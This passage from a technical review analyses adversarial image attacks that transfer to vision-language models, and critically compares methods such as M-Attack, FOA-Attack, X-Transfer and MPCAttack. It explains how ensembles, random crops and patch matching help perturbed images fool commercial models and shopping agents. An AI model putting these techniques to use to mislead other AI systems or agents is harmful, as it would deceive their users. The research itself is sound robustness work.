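Success figures can be compared only if they measure the same goal, because an attack can make captions much worse without any targeted success. In one test by Hu and colleagues, the attack reached its target on 177 of 214 images according to the CLIP classifier it was built on, but the captioning model BLIP-2 mentioned the target object in none of them. In their main captioning test, the consistency score GPT-4 gave BLIP-2's captions still fell from 75.0 to 59.0.

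| | Chain of Attack | M-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A chosen sentence | The content of a chosen picture | Any wrong description |
| Usual budget | 8 | 16 | 8 on average |
| Images | ImageNet validation photographs | 100 from a 2017 attack competition | 1,000 from Flickr30k |
| Judge compares the answer with | Original and target texts | The victim's description of the target picture | The clean photograph |

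Even for attacks with the same goal, six conditions have to match.

1. The perturbation budget. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 26% with a budget of 4, 82% with 8 and 95% with 16. The definition matters as well. Grounding-Driven Attack gives each pixel 20% of the budget and distributes the rest according to the pixel's relevance to the caption. With a budget of 8, a pixel three times as relevant as average may change by 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 × 3 = 20.8. When Zhang and colleagues limited every pixel to 8, the success rate on LLaVA fell from 55.4% to 48.8%.
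2. The image set. Some photographs are easier to disguise than others, and small samples add noise. With 100 images, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.
3. The resolution. Li and colleagues resized their images to 224 by 224 pixels, while Hu and colleagues used 384 by 384. A victim such as LLaVA-1.5, which takes 336 by 336, has to rescale both, and rescaling blends neighbouring pixel values that the attacker had set separately.
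4. The prompt. Xie and colleagues asked LLaVA about the content of the image, while Zhang and colleagues asked for a description in one sentence. A longer answer gives more chances to match a keyword, but the extra detail may lower its similarity to a short target.
5. The judge, including the exact model, its instructions and the texts or images it receives.
6. The threshold, including whether a score exactly on it passes.

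Papers that rerun older attacks under their own conditions avoid most of these problems, so comparisons within a paper are usually more reliable than those between papers. But a shared judge can still favour one kind of error, as the half points on LLaVA suggest. Publishing the victim models' answers alongside the scores would let other researchers apply a different judge or threshold without repeating the attack.

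## Why do images built against CLIP fool some models and not others?

Researchers call an attack "black-box" when the attacker has no access to the victim model's weights. They use the term both when the victim contains the surrogate's own image encoder, which anyone can download, and when it contains an unrelated encoder, perhaps one that its developers never released.

If an attacker made LLaVA's patch tokens identical to those of the target picture, LLaVA would have to answer as it does for the target. A model with a different encoder might not, because two pictures that produce the same tokens in one encoder can produce different tokens in another. To fool that model, the attacker depends on both encoders making the same mistake.

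Zhang and colleagues, who designed Grounding-Driven Attack, divide transfer into two steps. The altered image has to disturb the victim's encoder, and the disturbance then has to pass through the connecting network and the language model and change the answer. They object that most studies, including Chain of Attack, assume a victim with the same encoder as the surrogate or a very similar one. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) were stricter and excluded from their pool of surrogates every encoder they tested, including those inside the vision-language models.

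### Which encoders do the victims contain?

The next table lists five victim models from the AttackVLM and Chain of Attack tests. EVA-CLIP is related to CLIP but was trained separately. The third column shows how much MF-ii raised the CLIP score compared with unaltered photographs.

| Victim | Image encoder | Rise, AttackVLM | Targeted success, Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.298 | 94.2% |
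| SmallCap | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Not tested | 56.8% |
| LLaVA (LLaVA-1.5 7B for Chain of Attack) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.012 | 14.5% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 0.091 | Not tested |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 0.105 | Not tested |

All three of Chain of Attack's victims in the table contain an encoder from OpenAI's CLIP family, though none contains the exact surrogate, CLIP's ViT-B/16. Success still ranged from 94.2% to 14.5%, and half points probably account for most of the lower figure. Using an encoder from the same family as the surrogate is therefore not enough to produce results like UniDiffuser's, though it may be necessary.

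AttackVLM's results fit the overlap explanation even less well. The attack hardly affected LLaVA, which contains an original CLIP encoder, but had more effect on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, which use EVA-CLIP. The comparison is confounded, because Zhao and colleagues used several surrogates and the victims differ in much besides their encoders. For example, UniDiffuser takes in CLIP's global embedding, the vector that the attack aligns, while LLaVA takes in patch tokens. To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers have to hold the victim fixed and change the surrogate.

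### Changing the surrogate

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-1.5 with four untargeted attacks, building each attack on each of four encoders. The encoders included SigLIP, which learns from image-text pairs as CLIP does but with a different loss, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The table gives the share of captions that a language-model judge rejected as descriptions of the clean photograph.

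| Surrogate | Cui and colleagues' attack | AttackBard | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.8% | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 19.8% | 24.6% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 16.0% | 16.4% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

All four attacks work best with ViT-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses. Replacing it with ViT-B/16, another CLIP encoder from the same developer, lowers their success by 13 to 19 percentage points. SigLIP does about as well as ViT-B/16, so being in the CLIP family gives an encoder little advantage if it doesn't match the one in the target model.

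In the original table, VT-Attack and the attack by Cui and colleagues have identical results in every column for ViT-B/16, which may be a copying error. Grounding-Driven Attack and the attack by Cui and colleagues both compare the image with a caption, but DINOv2 has no text encoder, so part of their drop with DINOv2 may come from losing or replacing that comparison. AttackBard uses only image features, which makes it the fairest test across all four surrogates, and its success rate falls by more than half, from 38.4% to 16.4%. The paper gives no captioning error rate for unaltered photographs, so ordinary mistakes by LLaVA or the judge may contribute to the lowest success rates.

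Another possible explanation is that ViT-L/14, which is larger than ViT-B/16, is a better surrogate for any victim. Testing the same surrogates against a victim built on SigLIP would settle this. If SigLIP became the best surrogate, the match itself would have to matter. Zhang and colleagues compared surrogates only against LLaVA, so the closest evidence is the earlier result from *Adversarial Illusions*, where images did not transfer between a ResNet and Vision Transformers in either direction.

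Huang and colleagues found that result in only one direction when they tested untargeted attacks on CLIP encoders. Perturbations built on convolutional networks such as ResNets transferred poorly to Vision Transformers, but those built on Vision Transformers did transfer to convolutional networks. The two studies differ in their attack goals as well as their models, and an untargeted attack is easier. So architecture seems to affect transfer, but a difference in architecture doesn't always prevent it.

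### A probe with shopping agents

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested agents that shop from screenshots. They altered the picture of an expensive product so that an agent told to buy the cheapest one would click on it. In a short supplementary test, they varied which encoder they attacked.

| Target encoder | Expensive item chosen |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 52% |
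| SigLIP-SO400M | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 39% |

The order matches what encoder similarity would predict, with CLIP's close relative EVA-CLIP in second place. Qian and Kang caution that the test is preliminary and its values are not definitive. The 82% for CLIP is also the success rate they report for an attack with full access to one of their agents. If both figures come from the same set-up, the drop from 82% to 52% reflects both the change of encoder and the loss of access to the model.

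Each scenario in the benchmark contains one expensive and one cheap item. Without an attack, agents chose the expensive one about 4% of the time. Under attack, they chose it 39% to 52% of the time on the three other encoders, but an agent that was confused about the prices and clicked on either item at random would choose it half the time. These rates could therefore reflect confusion just as well as control over the agent's choice.

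### The same encoder in two different victims

A matching encoder doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds either. Zhang and colleagues also kept CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate and changed the victim. The next table compares Grounding-Driven Attack with two simpler attacks. The attack by Cui and colleagues also uses CLIP ViT-L/14 and moves the image's embedding away from its own text. The BLIP-2 attack uses gradients of the complete BLIP-2 model to change that model's output.

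| Victim | Image encoder | Grounding-Driven Attack | Cui and colleagues' attack | Attack on BLIP-2's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 41.8% | 28.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own Vision Transformer | 39.0% | 24.2% | 26.8% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% | 26.8% | 84.4% (full access) |
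| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

The two victims with CLIP ViT-L/14 come first in the Grounding-Driven Attack column, but they are 44 points apart. LLaVA's score is much closer to that of InternVL3, which has a different encoder, than to OpenFlamingo's. One reason is probably that OpenFlamingo is a weaker model. It misclassified 54.0% of unaltered pictures in a ten-class test, compared with 7.2% for LLaVA, and a model that often fails on clean pictures is easier to make fail on altered ones. LLaVA-1.5 also takes larger images than the original CLIP encoder, so it may match the surrogate closely but not exactly.

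The last two columns help show whether attacks on a model's internal representations transfer better than attacks on its output. Against InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, which contain neither surrogate's encoder, the two simple attacks differ by less than three points. Against LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, the embedding attack does far better. This suggests that targeting an embedding has no general advantage and helps mainly when the victim model contains the encoder the attacker used. But the two attacks differ in both surrogate and objective, so the comparison can't separate those effects.

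Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, conclude that the vulnerability spreads mainly through the visual encoder, even when an attacker optimises through the whole model. This is compatible with the gap between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, because the error may start in the encoder while the connecting network and language model still affect how much of it reaches the answer.

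### Do the models rely on different parts of the picture?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because models draw on different regions of an image. They compared pairs of patch-importance maps by taking the top 20% of patches in each map and dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one.

Two unrelated maps would also overlap by chance. If each set contains a random 20% of the patches, 4% of all patches fall in both and 36% fall in at least one. The expected score is therefore

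$$\frac{0.2\times0.2}{0.2+0.2-0.2\times0.2}=\frac{0.04}{0.36}\approx0.111$$

LLaVA's attention map scored 0.112 against CLIP ViT-L/14's and 0.109 against CLIP ViT-B/16's. Both scores are at chance level, even though LLaVA contains a ViT-L/14 encoder. The maps do differ, as Zhang and colleagues found, but this can't explain why attacks built on ViT-L/14 succeed far more often than those built on ViT-B/16, because both encoders' maps match LLaVA's about equally poorly. Attention maps are probably a poor guide to which pixel changes will transfer.

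Another map, which marks the patches that contribute most to the match between the picture and a caption, did better, scoring 0.223 against LLaVA's map. When Zhang and colleagues hid patches chosen this way, the victim's caption lost more of its original keywords than when they hid as many at random. VT-Attack's changes hardly followed these regions and reached only about 41% of the most relevant patches. This gives some support to the idea that content shared by the picture and its caption makes a more transferable target, at least for attacks that aim to ruin a description.

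### How much agreement does transfer need?

The effect of a small change can be estimated from gradients, as Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. Suppose L is the quantity that the attacker wants to raise in the victim, and δ is the change to the image. For a small change,

$$L_{\text{victim}}(x+\delta)-L_{\text{victim}}(x)\approx\delta\cdot\nabla L_{\text{victim}}(x)$$

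The attacker doesn't know the victim's gradient and uses the surrogate's in its place. With one step of size ε along the signs of the surrogate's gradient, a pixel value contributes to the attack if both gradients have the same sign there and works against it if they don't. If all entries of the victim's gradient have the same size and a share p of the signs agree, the surrogate achieves a fraction

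$$2p-1$$

of the largest possible gain. Agreement on 50% of the pixel values gives nothing, 55% gives a tenth of the maximum, and 100% gives all of it.

In the earlier linear example, a tenth of the maximum effect is still nearly 40 times the typical effect of random noise. Two models can therefore share some adversarial images even if their gradients look almost unrelated. This may also be why targeted attacks transfer so much less often. A small share of the maximum effect may be enough to push an answer away from the truth but too little to bring it to a chosen target.

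Real attacks take many steps, and encoders aren't linear, so two gradients that point in similar directions at the original photograph may diverge as the image changes. This condition therefore describes the early steps of an attack better than the later ones.

### Averaging over several encoders

An attacker can raise the share of matching signs without learning anything about the victim by attacking several surrogates at once, known as an ensemble. The usual method averages their losses, which also averages their gradients:

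$$\nabla L=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla L_i$$

The surrogates' gradients for a pixel add up when the same change helps on nearly all of them, and partly cancel when it helps on some and hurts on others.

Suppose that, for a single pixel value, each encoder's gradient is the sum of a shared part equal to 1 and its own random part with a standard deviation of 3. One encoder's gradient then has the same sign as the shared part about 63% of the time. Averaging the gradients of k encoders keeps the shared part and divides the standard deviation of the random part by √k. The sign is then right about 75% of the time with 4 encoders, 91% with 16 and 99.6% with 64. By the formula above, one, 4, 16 and 64 encoders achieve 26%, 50%, 82% and 99% of the gain available from the shared part. The early additions help most, because after 16 encoders there is little random variation left to cancel.

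Part of the victim model's gradient is specific to that model, and no ensemble of other models can predict it. As the ensemble grows, the success rate should therefore level off below that of an attack with full access to the victim.

AttackBard brought this method to commercial vision-language models in 2023. It alters a photograph so that its features move away from the original's on several surrogates at once. AttackBard reported that Google's Bard misdescribed 22% of the altered images. Any wrong description counted, so the figure doesn't show that an attacker could choose the answer. Because Bard's image encoder was not public, the attack was an early test of transfer to an unknown encoder.

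A second surrogate can make a large difference. In Qian and Kang's shopping test, images built on one open model made GPT-4o choose the expensive item in 13% of scenarios, and adding another open model raised this to 41%. The rates for Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet rose by similar amounts. These images also relied on knowledge of the page layout, and with only two items to choose from, it is again hard to tell whether the images controlled the model's choice or just confused it.

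### Choosing among 64 encoders

Large ensembles take a lot of compute because the attacker has to compute a gradient through every encoder at every step. X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, avoids most of this computation by choosing a few encoders from a large pool each time. It builds a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker can add to any photograph. Its main version is untargeted and uses a budget of 12.

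1. The attacker adds the current pattern to a batch of photographs.
2. Every encoder in the pool has a score, and the attacker selects the k encoders with the highest scores.
3. For each of these, the attacker measures how similar the embeddings of the altered photographs still are to those of the originals. High similarity means that the pattern isn't yet working on that encoder.
4. The attacker averages these losses, changes the pattern by a small step along the signs of the gradient, and clips it to the budget.
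5. The new losses update the scores of the selected encoders.

The attacker averages losses instead of embeddings because the encoders' embeddings differ in length. The score of encoder i is

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

R_i is a running average of the encoder's recent losses, n_i is the number of times the attacker has selected it, and n is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that resist the current pattern, and the second favours those the attacker has rarely tried. After 1,000 selections, an encoder selected 100 times gets a bonus of 0.37 and one selected 20 times gets 0.83. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, that difference is often enough for the attacker to select a neglected encoder again.

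Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, using eight image-classification datasets. They define success as the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 80% to 40% counts as 50% success.

| Encoders in the pool | Selected per step | Average success | Gain per added encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 1.4 points |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 0.3 points |
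| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 0.06 points |

The gain per encoder is more than 20 times smaller for the last additions than for the first. The number of encoders selected per step also rises, but this probably matters little, because with a pool of 16, selecting one per step did about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8.0.

The selection rule contributes less than the size of the pool. With 16 encoders, random selection reached 66.9% and selection by score reached 69.2%. Random selection therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement that score-based selection made over a single surrogate. Huang and colleagues call random sampling significantly worse, but most of the benefit seems to come from varying the encoders, however they are chosen.

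The point at which adding encoders stops helping the attack also depends on the victim model's task. Huang and colleagues tested the same patterns on OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, using two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets. Doubling the pool from 32 to 64 encoders made captions worse in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On MS-COCO, the relative drop in caption score grew from 52.9% to 64.1% for BLIP-2 and from 24.2% to 29.6% for LLaVA. In question answering, the attack was less effective with the larger pool in five of eight combinations, including every model on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs. Some of the small differences in either direction may be noise.

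The patterns fit the averaging explanation. Zhao and colleagues found no visible trace of the target in AttackVLM's perturbations. X-Transfer's patterns look like buildings mixed with meaningless text, and they become clearer as the pool of encoders grows, although the attack has no target. CLIP encoders matched some of these building-like patterns with words related to cheese, so the encoders aren't responding to what people see in them. But a pattern that has to work on many encoders seems to need large, regular structures, and fine noise that suits only one encoder averages out.

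### Encoders trained in different ways

When all the surrogates are versions of CLIP, averaging doesn't cancel the quirks they share, and adding more CLIP encoders only reinforces them. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MPCAttack, which uses three surrogates that learned in different ways. CLIP learned to match images with texts, InternVL3-1B learned to answer questions about images, and DINOv2 learned from images without text.

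The attacker scales the three embeddings of an image to length 1 and joins them into one vector. The attack then changes the image to move this vector closer to the target image's vector and further from the original's. For the CLIP part of the target's and original's vectors, the attacker blends an image embedding with a caption embedding, much as Chain of Attack does.

Li, Xu and colleagues describe the joint vector as a way to balance the three kinds of features adaptively. The algebra is simpler than that. Because each part has length 1, the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is just the average of the three separate similarities:

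$$\cos(z_{\text{adv}},z_{\text{tar}})=\frac{1}{3}\big(s_{\text{CLIP}}+s_{\text{InternVL}}+s_{\text{DINO}}\big)$$

Each of the three surrogates has a fixed weight of one third. The loss sets the balance between pulling towards the target and pushing away from the original, and this balance is the same for all three. Any advantage over an ordinary ensemble must come from this shared contrastive loss or from the choice of surrogates.

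The next table gives targeted success rates on ImageNet photographs for MPCAttack and two other attacks. M-Attack uses an ensemble of CLIP encoders. An answer counts as a success if a language-model judge rates its similarity to the victim's description of the target above 0.5.

| Victim | Chain of Attack | M-Attack | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.1% | 17.3% | 32.5% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 0.3% | 31.0% | 58.2% |
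| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.1% | 59.9% | 73.9% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 88.7% |

Chain of Attack's 0.1% on LLaVA is close to the 0.6% full-success rate implied by Xie and colleagues' own scores. Li, Xu and colleagues ran each competing attack with its original settings, so Chain of Attack may have had a perturbation budget of 8, compared with 16 for MPCAttack.

InternVL3 8B belongs to the same family as one of MPCAttack's surrogates, so it is a poor test of transfer to unrelated models. But MPCAttack's lead over M-Attack is larger on GLM-4.1V (27 points) than on InternVL3 (21 points), so family overlap can't account for the whole improvement. M-Attack also did better on InternVL3 than on LLaVA, even though its surrogates are CLIP encoders and LLaVA is the model that contains CLIP, so knowing which encoder a victim model uses isn't enough to predict how vulnerable it will be.

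Removing any of the three surrogates weakened MPCAttack, and removing CLIP weakened it most. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2, a later version of SigLIP, also reduced transfer, while replacing InternVL3-1B with a larger model from the same family improved it. CLIP seems to remain the most useful single surrogate, perhaps because so many vision-language models build on it or on encoders trained like it. MPCAttack's success also depends on the images and reference texts. Its average success rate across the four victims was 63.3% on ImageNet and 29.5% on Flickr30k, where the judge used human captions instead of the victim's own description.

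### Correcting a single surrogate's gradient

Yu and colleagues try to remove the part of one encoder's gradient that is specific to that encoder, rather than adding more encoders. To look for that part, they built perturbations from three starting images: a real photograph, random noise that changes at every step, and the average of all images in a dataset. The last two contain little or no recognisable content, so perturbations built from them should mostly reflect how the surrogate encoder behaves in general. They then added each perturbation to a real photograph and tested the resulting image on other models.

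Perturbations built without content lost more of their effect than those built from real photographs when tested on ALBEF and TCL, which process images and text differently from CLIP. They kept more of their effect on another CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. The surrogate's gradients also agreed better with those of ALBEF and TCL when the perturbations were built from real photographs. Yu and colleagues call the part of a perturbation that depends more on the surrogate than on the picture "surrogate-specific bias".

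Their comparison adjusts for the strength of each perturbation by dividing its success on other models by its success on the surrogate. All three kinds therefore score 100% on the surrogate, which makes the loss in transfer easier to compare but doesn't show which kind was strongest before the adjustment.

Their method, DeBias-Attack, keeps two perturbations. One comes from the real photograph, and the other comes from the average image with a little fresh noise at each step. Adding each perturbation to the photograph gives a main gradient g and a reference gradient r. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts the part of g that points in the same direction as r:

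$$g_{\text{new}}=g-\max\!\left(0,\frac{g\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\right)r$$

For example, if g = (0.8, 0.6) and r = (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 0.6). If g and r point in opposing directions, g stays as it is. The attacker repeats the correction throughout the attack because both gradients change with the image.

DeBias-Attack is untargeted and also replaces a word in the accompanying text, so it isn't a direct replacement for AttackVLM or Chain of Attack. Its correction may also weaken attacks on models related to the surrogate. Yu and colleagues' test suggests that the reference gradient contains quirks that related CLIP models share, and those quirks can help an attack transfer between them. Removing them should make most sense when the victim's encoder is unrelated to the surrogate, so an attacker who expects a victim built on CLIP might do better to leave them in.

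## What does matching a single embedding of the whole image miss?

AttackVLM matches one vector per image, which has 768 numbers in ViT-L/14. LLaVA-1.5's language model receives 576 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each from the same type of encoder, or 589,824 numbers in total. An attack can therefore match the global embedding and still leave most of the victim model's input unconstrained.

For small changes, linear algebra shows how loose the constraint is. ViT-B/32 turns the 150,528 values of a colour image into 512 numbers, so the matrix J of derivatives has 512 rows and 150,528 columns. A change δ to the pixels moves the embedding by about Jδ, and the equation Jδ = 0 has solutions in at least

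$$150{,}528-512=150{,}016$$

independent directions. Most of these changes would look like noise, not like a different scene, but another encoder may react to them strongly.

The embedding's 512 numbers have to encode objects, positions and counts together. Koishigarina and colleagues could still read from CLIP's image embeddings which property belonged to which object, though only in simple artificial scenes. But cosine similarity may give such details very little weight. Suppose that 95% of an embedding's squared length depends on which objects are present and 5% on how they are arranged, with the two parts at right angles. A picture with the right objects in an unrelated arrangement then has a similarity of 0.95 to the target, so an attack that reaches 0.9 could have the arrangement entirely wrong.

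The objective also acts on the wrong part of the encoder for victims like LLaVA, which use the patch tokens. CLIP computes the global embedding from the class token, so the attack changes the patch tokens only as far as they influence that token. The class token may come to resemble the target's while many patch tokens still encode the original street. This may partly explain why AttackVLM worked far better on UniDiffuser, which takes in the global embedding, than on LLaVA.

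Chain of Attack has the same problem because its fused embedding is also a single vector, with no more dimensions than the embedding of one image. The caption can mention a detail that the image embedding barely captures, such as the number of people, but the attack still adjusts the pixels only through the image's global embedding. In the baseball example, even the last caption described the wrong people.

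### What failed attacks have in common

Li and colleagues designed M-Attack after noticing that failed perturbations resembled uniform noise, which they interpret as a lack of structure. The distribution of a perturbation's values is weak evidence for this, because shuffling all the pixels would destroy any structure but leave the distribution unchanged. Their pictures of the perturbations are more informative, and the ones for AttackVLM show almost nothing recognisable.

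They also counted how often the victim answered a failed image with a vague description, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 6% | 11% | 45% |
| AnyAttack | 13% | 13% | 76% |
| AttackBard | 21% | 29% | 75% |

Li and colleagues summarise these figures as around 20%, but their average is 32% and they vary more by victim model than by attack. They say a failed perturbation either has no effect on the answer or disturbs it without conveying the target. On GPT-4o, AttackVLM seems to fail mostly in the first way, since 94% of the answers were not vague. The table has no row for unaltered photographs, and the test images measured only 224 by 224 pixels, so the models might have called some of them "blurry" without any attack.

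When Li and colleagues compared objectives, matching the whole altered image to the whole target gave the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on the victims. MF-it showed the same pattern when compared with MF-ii, but MF-it targets a sentence and MF-ii targets a picture, so the gap between image and text embeddings could explain the difference. Li and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because both versions target a picture, which rules out that explanation.

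### Comparing random crops

M-Attack changes what the surrogate receives at each step.

1. The attacker cuts a random rectangle out of the current image, covering at least half of its area, and enlarges it to the original size.
2. The attacker does the same with the target picture, or leaves it whole.
3. Several surrogates embed both pictures, and the attacker averages the cosine similarities.
4. The attacker takes one signed gradient step on the pixels inside the crop and draws new crops for the next step.

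Write T_s for the random crop of the altered image, T_t for the treatment of the target and f_1 to f_m for the surrogates' image encoders. The objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T_s,T_t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(T_s(x+\delta)),\,f_j(T_t(x_{\text{tar}}))\big)\right]$$

The expectation averages over random crops, so a pattern scores poorly if it works only when the encoder receives all of it at one exact scale and position. The attacker needs a pattern whose parts each move the embedding towards the target.

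Two crops that each cover more than half the image must overlap, so successive steps revise some of the same pixels. If the crops are square, the smallest has sides 71% as long as the image's and, wherever it lies, contains the middle 41% of the width and height, or 17% of the area. Every crop therefore includes the centre, but few include any given corner. Heat maps show the perturbation gathering in the middle as the attack proceeds. Li and colleagues describe this as a focus on areas rich in meaning, but the crop geometry would produce it even in a photograph with nothing at its centre.

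Their ablations show which part of the method matters.

- Cropping the altered image is essential. Without it, most attacks fail.
- Cropping the target makes little difference.
- Random rotation or translation of the image also gives decent results, while random changes to its colours do not.
- Attacking one surrogate instead of several lowers success by about 40%.
- Small crops do worse than large ones. Success on GPT-4o was 57% with crops of 10% to 40% of the area and 95% with crops of at least half, while on Claude 3.5 it was 0% and 26%.

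Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that matching local regions can align two images more closely, and that the perturbations should be stronger as a result. Their own experiment undermines the second step, because whole-image matching aligned the images best by the surrogates' measure but transferred worst. Closer alignment on a surrogate is therefore a poor guide to success on a victim model.

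Published results disagree on how badly whole-image matching performs. With one large OpenCLIP encoder as the surrogate and a budget of 16, Li and colleagues measured a 2% success rate for AttackVLM on GPT-4o. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.9% for the same attack, encoder, budget and pass mark. Different image samples can't plausibly explain such a large gap. In a separate table, Jia and colleagues report a keyword matching rate of only 7% for AttackVLM on GPT-4o, which fits the lower figure much better. Later tests on newer commercial models found success rates of 0% to 5%. Most of the evidence favours Li and colleagues' result, although their group also ran the later tests.

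### Matching groups of patches

FOA-Attack, by Jia and colleagues, keeps M-Attack's crops and adds a second objective for the patch tokens. It sorts each image's patch tokens into a few groups with similar content and represents each group by its average. It must then decide which group in the altered image should match which group in the target. It treats this as an optimal transport problem, which asks how to move goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest total cost.

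Write X_a for the average of group a in the altered image and Y_b for the average of group b in the target. With n groups in each picture, the attacker computes

$$C_{ab}=1-X_a\cdot Y_b,\qquad L_{\text{local}}=\sum_{a,b}\pi_{ab}\,C_{ab}$$

C_ab is the cost of pairing the two groups, and π_ab is the amount of group a that the plan assigns to group b. Each row and column of π adds up to 1/n. The constraints printed in the paper make them add up to 1, but its update formulas give 1/n. The iterative Sinkhorn algorithm finds a plan with a low total cost, and the attacker changes the pixels to lower that cost further.

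Suppose the target has one group for an otter and one for a river. In the altered image, the first group is at a distance of 0.2 from the otter and 0.9 from the river, while the second is at 0.8 and 0.3. Pairing the first with the otter and the second with the river gives an average distance of 0.25, compared with 0.85 the other way round. The plan puts almost all its weight on the pairing with the lower average, so the attack makes the first region more like an otter and the second more like a river. Matching a single global embedding doesn't assign different regions to different parts of the target.

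The division is still coarse. Every group counts equally, whether it contains five patches or 200, so a second otter can join the otter group without changing the group's average much. The tokens also carry some information about position, but the objective doesn't include location, so nothing in it requires the otter to be on the left.

Jia and colleagues tested the components of FOA-Attack on 100 images. The attack starts with three groups per image and tries again with five if it fails. They also tested a version that continues to eight and then ten groups.

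| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack, first attempt only | 76% | 12% |
| FOA-Attack with a second attempt | 81% | 16% |
| The same, without matching groups of patches | 76% | 12% |
| The same, without matching whole images | 78% | 14% |
| The same, with equal weights for all surrogates | 79% | 13% |
| FOA-Attack with up to four attempts | 84% | 18% |

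Matching groups of patches seems to be the most useful component, since removing it lowers the attack's success the most. But a single attempt with it fools GPT-4o on only three more images than M-Attack does, and Claude 3.5 on two more. The second attempt adds more images than that on both models. M-Attack's crops are random, so rerunning it on its own failures would probably add some images too, but Jia and colleagues don't report that comparison. The method also needs feedback from the victim model if the attacker uses the model's answer to learn that the first attempt failed.

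FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack is larger in a test on 1,000 images, at 79.6% to 68.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and 70.7% to 52.6% on the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL. These leads are too large to be sampling error, but the test doesn't show how much of them comes from the patch objective and how much from the second attempt.

### Matching earlier layers

SGHA-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, also uses information missing from the final embedding, but takes it from earlier layers of the encoder. Early layers mainly represent simple patterns, and later ones represent meaning. Two encoders that differ in depth or patch size may still share some intermediate features, so an attack that changes the intermediate layers might depend less on one surrogate.

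The attacker first generates several pictures of the target sentence and keeps those that fit it best, each with a weight w_k. At each of several layers l, the attacker then compares the altered image with the weighted average of these pictures:

$$L_{\text{layers}}=\sum_{l}\left[\lambda_1\big(1-\cos(c_l,\hat c_l)\big)+\lambda_2\big(1-\cos(\bar p_l,\hat p_l)\big)\right]$$

Here c_l is the altered image's class token at layer l, and p̄_l is the average of its patch tokens. The vectors with hats are the corresponding averages for the target pictures, and λ_1 and λ_2 are weights. Another term projects the intermediate class tokens into the space CLIP uses to compare images with text and aligns them with the target sentence.

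The attack matches more layers, but only two vectors from each. Averaging the patch tokens discards spatial detail, so swapping the tokens of two regions would not change p̄_l. Wang and colleagues chose to average them because this avoids matching individual patches between encoders with different patch sizes.

Using several target pictures doesn't make the final-layer target more detailed either. Write û for the altered image's embedding and t̂_k for that of target picture k, all scaled to length 1. Then

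$$\sum_k w_k\,(\hat u\cdot\hat t_k)=\hat u\cdot\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\hat t_k\Big)$$

The attacker again aims at one fixed vector. That vector keeps what the pictures have in common, such as the otter and the river, and weakens what differs between them, such as which side of the river the otter is on. This may help transfer by making the target less dependent on the quirks of one picture, but it gives the attacker less control over details.

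Wang and colleagues report better transfer than earlier methods on both open and commercial models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) later re-tested the attack for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, their paper on a rival method. They found success rates of only 1% to 4% on six commercial models, no better than AttackVLM's. The generated target pictures were not available, so they used the official code's fallback, which takes the target image itself. Their result is therefore not a fair test of the whole method, but it suggests that matching intermediate layers adds little without several target pictures or random crops.

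### Reducing the noise from random crops

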